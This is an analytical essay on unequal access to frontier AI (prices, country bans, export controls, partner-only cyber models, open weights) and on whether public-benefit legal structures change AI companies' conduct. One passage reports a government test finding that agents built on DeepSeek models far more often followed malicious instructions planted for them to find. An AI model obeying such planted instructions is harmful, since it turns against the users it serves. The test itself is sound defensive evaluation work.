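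The gap is much wider for agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In late September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents powered by Astra that keep working between conversations. At first, individuals could get one only with a Pro plan, which costs at least $100 a month. By early December, OpenAI was offering them worldwide to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

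That is good evidence that new abilities reach cheaper plans quickly. But extending them from the $20 plan to free users is harder, because each additional free user costs money. When Astra launched, OpenAI left open whether free users would ever get it, according to it-daily. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the improved version released in November again went to paying customers.

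Giving free users access to the most capable models would be expensive. Developers pay $10 for every million tokens they send to the original Astra and $50 for every million it writes, according to Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 1.1 billion free users had Astra write 10,000 tokens a day, enough for one modest task, the output would cost 50 cents per person per day at that price, or about $200 billion a year in total. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and they are falling. Keverenge reports that the November version does a task for less than a third of what its predecessor cost. Another reduction of that size would bring the total in this example down to roughly $20 billion a year, which a very large advertising business could plausibly cover.

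Advertising already helps pay for free access, as OpenAI's finance chief explained in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). It may not encourage the company to serve the poorest people, because advertisers pay more to reach people with money to spend. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that Brockman had told staff to prioritize the present value of future revenue, which makes the number of active users less central as a measure of success. By the revenue measure, one subscriber with a $500 plan could easily outweigh hundreds of free users in a poor country.

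The user count is uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, who counted visitors without an account by their browser cookies, so someone who used a phone and a laptop could be counted twice. If OpenAI still counts this way, the 1.2 billion is an upper limit, and at most about one in seven people uses ChatGPT each week. The 100 million paying users, including business accounts, are little more than 1% of humanity.

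OpenAI also describes its users as representative, saying that it has as many women as men and more people who earn under $100,000 than over. Equal use by women and men is a real achievement for a new technology. The income claim is much weaker evidence that the users are representative, since nearly everyone in the world earns less than $100,000.

### Prices and use around the world

The World Bank put economic output per person in 2024 at about $86,000 in the United States, $2,700 in India and $1,100 in Uganda. The table compares those figures with the US price of a year's subscription.

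| Plan | Cost a year | United States | India | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $240 | 0.3% | 9% | 22% |
| Pro, $100 a month | $1,200 | 1.4% | 44% | 109% |
| Pro, $200 a month | $2,400 | 2.8% | 89% | 218% |
| Pro, $500 a month | $6,000 | 7% | 222% | 545% |

Plus, the cheapest individual plan that includes Astra, costs more than a fifth of Uganda's output per person. Most people have less than an average share of their country's output, so the table probably understates the burden.

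OpenAI charges less in some countries. It introduced ChatGPT Go in India in 2025 for 399 rupees a month, so a year's subscription cost about 2% of the country's annual output per person. It later offered Indians 12 months free. In October 2026 it began accepting MoMo, a Vietnamese payment app, which helps people who have no credit card. But Go provides more messages, uploads and images, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* explains, and does not include the best model.

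Surveys of use also show a gap, though a smaller one than the prices suggest. In a January 2026 report, Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones. The difference had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. Income explains only part of the gap. The United Arab Emirates reached 64%, while the United States, where many of the leading models are developed, reached 28%.

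India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to Particle.news' *ChatGPT Hits 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Subscribers Top 50 Million* (2026). That was 11% of the total, though India has almost 18% of the world's people. Anthropic's models had reached even fewer people in poor countries. In September 2025 the company reported that Indians used Claude about a quarter as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict, and Nigerians a fifth as much.

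OpenAI can answer that poor countries are catching up, since its 2025 study found that ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. This is compatible with the widening gap that Microsoft reported, because use in poor countries started so low that it can grow at a faster rate while the absolute gap still widens. If the difference in growth rates lasts, the gap will eventually close.

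No AI company can reach "everyone on Earth" by itself. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. They need a connection and a device before the price of ChatGPT matters to them, and OpenAI did not mention either in its plan.

### Limits set by companies and governments

Other people are online and could pay, but companies or governments exclude them, for a variety of reasons.

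| Limit | Who set it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT or Claude in mainland China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | The companies, partly to obey US sanctions | Law in the sanctioned countries; security as well in Anthropic's case. OpenAI has explained little about China |
| No Claude for companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate | Anthropic | Law, security and national strategy |
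| Controls on exports of advanced AI chips | The US government | National security and strategy |
| Dots came to Europe's Pro users about two months late | OpenAI | None in the launch notice; European law is the likeliest cause |
| No Astra on the free plan | OpenAI | None; probably cost |
| The strongest cyber models only for selected partners | Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety |
| Restricted findings about weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety |

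The four countries in the first row have about a fifth of the world's population, so a promise to everyone on Earth excludes more than 1.6 billion people unless governments or OpenAI change their policies. OpenAI isn't solely responsible, since China requires public chatbots to register and follow its censorship rules. But when OpenAI blocked Chinese developers from its models in 2024, it said only that it did not support their region.

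In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not offer Claude, including China. It had already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance China's military or build competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

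The security argument is reasonable for a state-linked technology company but much weaker for, say, a Singaporean game studio with a Chinese parent, which the rule treats the same way. Anthropic could defend a broad rule by pointing out that it can't easily investigate each customer. Still, ordinary employees and customers of these companies lose access because of who owns the shares, and Anthropic's commitment to "humanity" gives them no way to object.

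US export controls work further up the supply chain. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow its military use of AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world and also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell a fairly powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. These decisions affect how many people a Chinese company can serve and how soon it can train a better model, though they don't stop anyone from using a chatbot.

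### Models for selected partners

Anthropic and OpenAI have the best safety case for limiting access when a model can find and exploit software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before attackers had equally good tools. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Two months later, the newsletter *Welcome to June 9, 2026* (theinnermostloop, 2026) relayed reports that Anthropic would soon release a related model widely, with substantial guardrails, and keep the strongest cyber capability inside Glasswing.

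OpenAI sorts its customers in a similar way. In May it had three levels of access for cybersecurity work, according to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026). Everyone got the standard safeguards, verified defenders met fewer refusals, and people authorized to test systems by attacking them could use a more permissive model. Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as having critical cyber capability. OpenAI gave it first to customers in the Daybreak programme, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and opened it to paying users over the following days.

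Restricted access can still produce a broad benefit. If Apple or Microsoft uses Mythos to fix a flaw, every owner of its devices is safer. Wider access carries a risk, because a criminal with the same model would need to find only one unfixed flaw. But AI companies choose who counts as a defender. The largest technology firms were an obvious first choice because so many people use their products, while a hospital in Kampala or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software is much harder to verify. Companies with access also gain a commercial advantage, at least for a few months.

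OpenAI's programme for biologists has similar limits. It offers approved laboratories up to 30 free ChatGPT accounts for up to a year, and they can apply separately for access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. OpenAI opened applications in October, but only to universities in the United States.

The newest restriction covers information about weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to this information and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the government about the weaknesses and said the public faced no immediate threat. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research.

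Publishing a method for breaking widely used encryption before anyone has a replacement would harm nearly everyone who banks online, so temporary secrecy probably serves humanity better than openness. But the NSA both protects American systems and collects intelligence, so it could use an unrepaired weakness to spy on people in other countries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

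### Open weights as another way to share

A company that releases open weights gives up the power to make most of these choices, including which countries to exclude.

Meta made the best-known corporate case for open models in July 2024, when it released its largest Llama model. In an open letter, Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers could adapt an open model, keep their data private and avoid depending on a supplier. He wrote that open models would also benefit more people around the world and prevent a few companies from concentrating power. He acknowledged that openness served Meta's interests too. Apple's control of the iPhone had long limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta's business was not selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away.

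Even then, Meta required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice its largest rivals, to get special permission to use Llama. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without the weights. The safety concern may well be sincere, but Meta had also begun spending far more on AI, which gave it a stronger reason to keep the results to itself.

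After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a licence that allows almost any use. The larger one runs on a single data-centre chip and the smaller one on a good laptop. Because nobody can recall a downloaded model, OpenAI tested the risk before the release by training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Altman presented the release partly as a way for the world to build on American technology and democratic values.

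Chinese developers now lead in open models, although their best ones are some months behind the strongest closed models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that he saw open-sourcing as more cultural than commercial, and that giving things away earned a company respect. He also thought a closed model would protect a lead only briefly. China's government has made sharing AI part of its diplomacy. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology with poorer nations.

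Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, sells the cloud computing that many people use to run them. A company with too few advanced chips to serve customers worldwide also loses less by letting others run its model. And foreign customers who hesitate to send their data to China may be happy to run a Chinese model on their own computers. But Alibaba kept its largest 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, closed, which suggests that Chinese companies may release fewer models openly, as Meta did, if they think they can earn more that way.

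In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk, The Record reported. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

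Some of the worry is justified. A US government institute tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that agents built on the most secure one were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. But a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't have to send data to China. The lawmakers' argument also focuses on American security and does little to address the interests of people elsewhere. A start-up in Nairobi gains from a free, capable model whichever country produced it, and would gain more if American companies released better ones to compete.

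Open weights don't enable everyone to run the best models. The largest have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and need servers that few individuals can afford. Most people therefore use them through companies that charge for the service, though competition between these companies keeps the price down.

### Is access itself the benefit?

OpenAI's plan and Friar's essay together supply an argument that giving people access is the main way to benefit humanity:

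1. Capable AI helps people to do more of what they have chosen to do.
2. People know their own needs best, so a general tool will help more of them than any fixed programme of aid.
3. If nearly everyone has the tool, power stays widely distributed and society can adapt better to shocks.
4. A company can supply everyone, because costs keep falling and revenue from some users pays for others.
5. Spreading access is therefore the best way for an AI company to benefit all of humanity.

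Decent evidence supports the first two premises. Friar reports that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. In OpenAI's 2025 study, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. People evidently find uses that no company or aid agency would have planned for them, though frequent use doesn't prove that they are better off.

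The third premise is the weakest. Tech Edition's *OpenAI outlines vision for a personal AI assistant for everyone* points out that OpenAI would still decide how everyone's personal AGI works, what safeguards it has and which capabilities it gains. Users don't elect OpenAI's directors or receive its profits. If a billion people depend on one supplier, each may become more capable while the supplier gains more power than any of them does.

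Power also depends on how much AI people have compared with others. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every human workday, and the company had internal models that it had not released. A free user with unlimited text chats has nothing comparable. Altman and Pachocki agree with the principle, writing that a good future can't be one where a few institutions "control most of the capability and most of the upside". Open weights, or several strong suppliers, would do more to prevent that concentration than a larger number of ChatGPT accounts.

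Wide access can also make misuse easier. OpenAI's founders hoped that many people with AI would restrain the few who abused it, but the companies no longer rely on this in cybersecurity, as Glasswing and OpenAI's access levels show. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold particular abilities for a time, but it hardly justifies denying people help with a medical bill or a school subject. OpenAI can consistently promise everyone a capable assistant while refusing most people a tool for breaking into computers, as long as it admits that the two are different products.

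The effect on work is a harder objection for OpenAI to answer. A translator may work twice as fast with ChatGPT, but it gives her no advantage when everyone has it, and some of her clients will stop hiring her. The few dollars a month she saves on a free plan won't replace her income. Her clients gain from cheaper translation, and so do people who could never afford a translator. The total benefits may well exceed her loss, but OpenAI's pledge to benefit "all of humanity" includes her.

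Friar expects AI to open "a market far beyond the work we do today", which would create new jobs for some of those who lose theirs. OpenAI also says in its policy agenda that it will work with governments on ideas such as portable benefits, tax changes, public wealth funds and stronger safety nets. OpenAI can widen access by itself, but most of these measures depend on legislators, and it has not said what it would contribute if they fail to act.

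## Whether legal structure changes what companies do

Google's AI lab belongs to an ordinary company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a trust that helps choose its directors, and OpenAI is a PBC controlled by a nonprofit. If legal structure matters, the three should behave differently when their missions cost them money. In a November 2026 study for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque compared them and found that all three put money first. Her comparison gives good reason to think that legal form alone doesn't make a company keep its promise, but it can't show that the form has no effect.

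### The AI Now comparison

Lévesque asks whether the companies' structures have "any bearing on their concrete actions". She describes each structure and then compares the company's conduct with its mission. OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation, so she can compare its conduct under different structures as well as with that of its rivals.

All three companies start from the view that AI matters too much to society to leave to ordinary corporate incentives. But Lévesque finds that they end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest", and her main explanation is the cost of building AI. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. A company in that position needs investors to pay for next year's computers. In *Coming Soon*, a summary that AI Now published two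 weeks before the study, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to further weaken the incentive to put the mission first.

One clear failure is enough to show that an unusual legal structure does not guarantee how a company will behave, and OpenAI's removal of its profit cap is a good candidate. But three companies are too few to show that structure makes no difference. They also differ in their founders, customers and cash, any of which could explain a difference in conduct or hide one. Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self has a similar weakness. OpenAI loosened its structure because it needed money, and that need may also explain its new behaviour.

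The phrase "any tensions" is also too strong. Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and Google left a drone contest after an internal ethics review. Lévesque could answer that such refusals protect a company's reputation and therefore its income, which may be partly true. But if every sacrifice is treated as marketing, nothing a company does could be evidence against her finding.

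It would be fairer to settle in advance what would count. Her finding would be in trouble if:

- a company knowingly gave up a lot of revenue and got no obvious commercial return over the next few years;
- an ordinary company took the same business on the terms it had refused;
- board minutes or testimony showed that directors had refused because of a duty in the company's legal documents;
- companies behaved differently after changing their form, while similar companies that kept theirs did not.

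Anthropic's refusal comes close to meeting the second condition, because Google accepted broad military use two months later. It is too early to tell whether the refusal meets the first condition, and nobody has shown that it meets the third. The better evidence for the third condition comes from OpenAI, whose safety committee formally asked for two delays to model releases. The committee has that power only because of OpenAI's structure, though a short delay may do the company very little harm.

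Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* makes the opposite case to Lévesque's. It describes Anthropic as a company that exists mainly to pursue a social mission, whereas OpenAI increasingly separates its business from its foundation's philanthropy. If so, Anthropic's directors have more reason to see a lucrative contract as a threat to the company's purpose, while OpenAI's can take the contract and leave the foundation to do good with its share of the profits. The companies' dealings with the Pentagon fit this account, but the founders' convictions alone would explain them equally well, because people who care more about a mission are also more likely to choose a strict legal structure.

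Lévesque also proposes ways to make the companies keep their promises, including shareholder activism and the disclosure duties of listed companies. A listed company may not mislead investors about anything important to them. If Anthropic told investors that it held back unsafe models but secretly released them, shareholders could sue if the share price fell when this became known. Any damages, though, would compensate the shareholders for their own losses. American courts tend to dismiss claims about vague aspirations, so a specific promise about testing would be far more useful in court than a promise to benefit humanity. Activists can't expect to win many votes either, because the founders hold a majority of the general vote at both Alphabet and Anthropic.

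### xAI's lapsed benefit status

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its public benefit status. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, traced the changes in Nevada's records. xAI registered as an ordinary business in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, the following month. Its new purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI amended its charter again to end the status and did not announce the change.

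It took 15 months for xAI's decision to drop its benefit corporation status to become widely known. xAI told the court it was a Nevada benefit corporation when it joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2024, and again in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) called xAI a public benefit corporation (PBC) in its April counterclaims. Fortune (2025) also called it one in May, as did the Future of Life Institute (2025) in July. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report, even Musk's lawyer seemed not to know. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, which attacks PBC status as "ethics-washing", uses xAI as an example of a PBC after it had stopped being one.

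Nevada requires benefit corporations to report every year on their effect on society, and according to The Decoder, an outsider must assess how well they have done. MediaPost reports that xAI delivered none of these reports. It held the status for only about 13 months, so it may have owed just one, but that report would have been the public's main chance to see how the company judged itself. If people had been expecting it, they might have noticed sooner that xAI had given up the status. Failure to report is common. In 2015 the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he examined had published the report their state required.

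Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years, but Anthropic (2026) has published a *Public Benefit Report* and promised a new one every year. The report divides the mission into five goals, the last being that everyone shares AI's benefits, and ends with comments from the trust. Anthropic chose the goals itself, and the foreword consists largely of success stories, such as health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo using Claude during an Ebola outbreak. Even so, critics can compare next year's report with this one.

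It is hard to tell whether losing benefit corporation status changed what xAI did. A month later, the company began using dozens of natural gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis. The pollution controls that xAI and its supplier had promised were still not in place when MediaPost wrote about them in 2025. The timing is only weak evidence of a link, because a data centre takes more than a month to plan. A benefit corporation could probably have approved the turbines too, as long as its directors had considered the pollution. The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2025 that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission. If that is right, xAI's amendment removed a form of public enforcement that PBCs in Delaware don't have.

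In February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued the two companies together at $1.25 trillion, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and earning little. Isidore's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies* suggests that the merger reflects how much cash xAI needs to compete. DeepMind's founders negotiated conditions before selling to Google, but Musk was on both sides of the xAI deal, and xAI no longer had a benefit status to negotiate over.

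A Delaware PBC can lose its status almost as easily. Since 2020, an ordinary majority of the voting shares has been enough to turn a PBC into a normal company, unless its certificate requires more. OpenAI's mission is much better protected than xAI's was, because the company needs its nonprofit's written approval to change it.

### Public benefit corporations outside AI

Few PBCs have listed shares, and all the others are far smaller than Anthropic. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies.

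Veeva is the most useful of the three cases because it went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021, with about 99% of votes cast in favor. Investors in a successful company evidently didn't see the form as a threat. But Veeva's stated benefits are making its customers' industries more productive and creating good jobs, which a growing software company would probably do anyway.

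Warby Parker gives away a pair of glasses for every pair it sells. It started in 2010, three years before Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC), so the legal form can't have caused the giving. After paying claims, Lemonade donates part of the leftover premiums to charities its customers choose, which also helps it sell insurance. Neither company has publicly faced a choice as costly as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, so they offer little evidence of what directors do when mission and profit seriously conflict.

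Ben & Jerry's did face such a conflict. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, the sale agreement left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, which an ordinary subsidiary would be unlikely to have done. But Unilever owned the business, and a year later it sold the Israeli part to a local company that kept selling the ice cream in the territories. The legal structure changed what Ben & Jerry's decided but had no lasting effect on where its ice cream was sold.

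The legal scholars Fried and Reiter compare Ben & Jerry's with OpenAI and Anthropic in a paper that Governance Intelligence summarizes. Investors supply the money in all three, but "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice. Fried and Reiter worry about structures that leave investors too little control, while Lévesque worries that the structures are too weak to resist financial pressure. Both can be right, because freeing insiders from investors lets them sacrifice profit but doesn't make them do it.

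Nobody appears to have shown, by comparing similar companies with and without the form, that becoming a PBC changes conduct. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations in the United States. More than 3,000 of them were in Colorado, where only about 1,000 were in good standing in April 2026. The Center found no comprehensive public list in Delaware, which it expects to be one of the main locations. Without such a list, researchers can't easily match companies that became PBCs with similar ones that didn't and compare how they treated workers or customers before and after.

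Lawsuits also provide little evidence, because there have been so few. An online analysis of OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance by jeanne-s quotes legal literature that found "no reported cases of a shareholder successfully suing to protect the public benefit mission". This is probably because shareholders have little reason to sue. They would pay the lawyers, other people would get most of the benefit, and winning might reduce the value of their own shares. Another possible explanation is that directors keep their promises.

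### Why missions drift

The simplest explanation is that public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate", as an expert quoted by TIME put it, so what they do depends on who can pressure them.

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one source of pressure on companies, which they called "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their argument. Suppose a bidder wants to buy a listed company and raise its profits by polluting more. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would gain $10,000 by accepting the offer. She would give up $50,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone, but her shares have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. The pollution therefore counts for $5 in her decision, and she sells. If the other shareholders reason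 the same way, the bid succeeds even though most of them would prefer it to fail. Directors who want to keep their jobs may start polluting first, to make the company less attractive to a bidder.

Hart and Zingales suggested giving control to a founder or a board that shareholders can't easily remove. Someone with most of the votes but the same 1,000 shares would weigh the full $50,000 against $10,000 and refuse the bid. Anthropic's founders have this kind of control, so a hostile bidder can't win by persuading thousands of small shareholders.

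The Harvard chapter argues that AI companies have protected themselves from shareholders but not from "superstakeholders", its term for staff and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. These groups can put pressure on a company without votes by withholding talent or computing power. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board was safe from its shareholders, but it gave way to employees who owned shares and to Microsoft, which supplied the computers.

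Pay in shares gives staff a reason to favour profit, which explains OpenAI's crisis well, but staff don't always act on that reason. Anthropic's employees also own shares, and there was no public sign of a revolt when Amodei put billions of dollars at risk. Many of them had joined because of the mission, and about half have pledged shares to charity.

Kreps worries about competition from less restricted Chinese models, which would remain even if AI labs had no shareholders. A nonprofit lab would also be tempted to loosen its models' guardrails if it believed, as OpenAI did when it wrote its Charter, that it could do good only by staying near the front of the field. A company's certificate of incorporation can't remove this pressure because it doesn't bind rivals.

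The idea that companies abandon promises because they need outside capital fits OpenAI and xAI best. It fits Google poorly, because Google dropped its weapons exclusion even though it could pay for its AI from its other businesses.

### Humanity as a beneficiary

Some critics object to the promise itself, whatever the company's legal structure. Humanity as a whole can't say what it needs or complain about how it is treated, as a hospital charity's patients can, so the company ends up deciding what humanity wants and whether humanity has received it.

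*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* makes a similar point about the "public interest", which appears in both government policies and AI companies' mission statements. Almost everyone supports it, but it has no agreed definition, and people disagree about what it requires. Anthropic's version is even looser because it refers to humanity's "long-term" benefit. Its directors could accept harm to people alive today for much larger gains to people not yet born, who can't object if the gains never come.

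Companies can consult some of the people affected. Anthropic says it asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. A survey that large is useful, but its respondents already used Claude, so it left out people who can't get access, people who refuse to use AI, and most of those whose work AI may replace. Anthropic also chose the questions and didn't have to act on the answers.

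*AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) distinguishes freedom to choose among the options on a screen from influence over what those options are. It argues that teachers should have a say in how AI is used at school, and that residents should have a say in data centres planned near them. *A Day Late and a Dollar Short* (Hubert, 2026) quotes Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, who says that many people in the industry think they believe in democracy but don't think of it as "directly involving people in decisions". According to Siddarth, they assume that the public wouldn't understand or that involving them can't be done.

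The dispute over xAI's turbines in Memphis shows how much easier it is to act for a smaller group. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, accused xAI of violating the Clean Air Act, which lets ordinary people sue over pollution and sets limits that a court can check. The residents didn't need to show that xAI had failed humanity. A company that wanted its promise to mean more could similarly name particular groups, set a standard for each and give them a way to complain.

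Naming specific groups would narrow the promise, and there is a case for keeping it broad. AI may affect people whom nobody thought to name, and a company could use a promise to a few groups as an excuse to ignore everyone else. A company could keep "humanity" in its certificate and still make specific commitments to workers, neighbours and users.

### What a public mission can still do

Defenders of these missions argue that a promise can influence a company even if nobody sues to enforce it. It attracts employees who believe in the mission and may then hold the company to it, as Google's staff did over Project Maven. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the two largest AI companies of gambling, according to Akrawi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. A public resignation by someone who joined for the mission can embarrass a company more than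 an outsider's criticism, but it leaves one fewer critic inside. Managers can also weaken internal pressure. Ebrahim cites a report by the news outlet Platformer that OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

A written mission also gives outsiders something to quote, as Not for Private Gain did when it petitioned the two attorneys general over OpenAI's restructuring. People protesting against ordinary companies rarely have such a clear promise to cite, or an official with a duty to enforce it. When xAI dropped its promise, nobody outside the company was watching closely enough to object in time.

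The companies' defence is that a laboratory needs capital to have any influence. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that money for its charitable work would grow with the company's revenue and profits. A laboratory that wants to build the most powerful models does need billions of dollars. But capital is not the only source of influence. Not for Private Gain helped to change OpenAI's plans, and that did not require building any models. The companies' argument also sets no limit on concessions to investors, since a company can defend each new one as necessary to stay influential. It would be more convincing if companies said in advance which terms they would refuse, as Anthropic had done in its usage policy before the Pentagon dispute.

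AI labs may need to concede less to investors than they think. Altman said in 2025 that raising money might "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", Fortune reported, but investors accepted nonprofit control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* said that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to value its shares less. Perhaps it did, but investors still bought shares at a price that valued the company at about $1.4 trillion.
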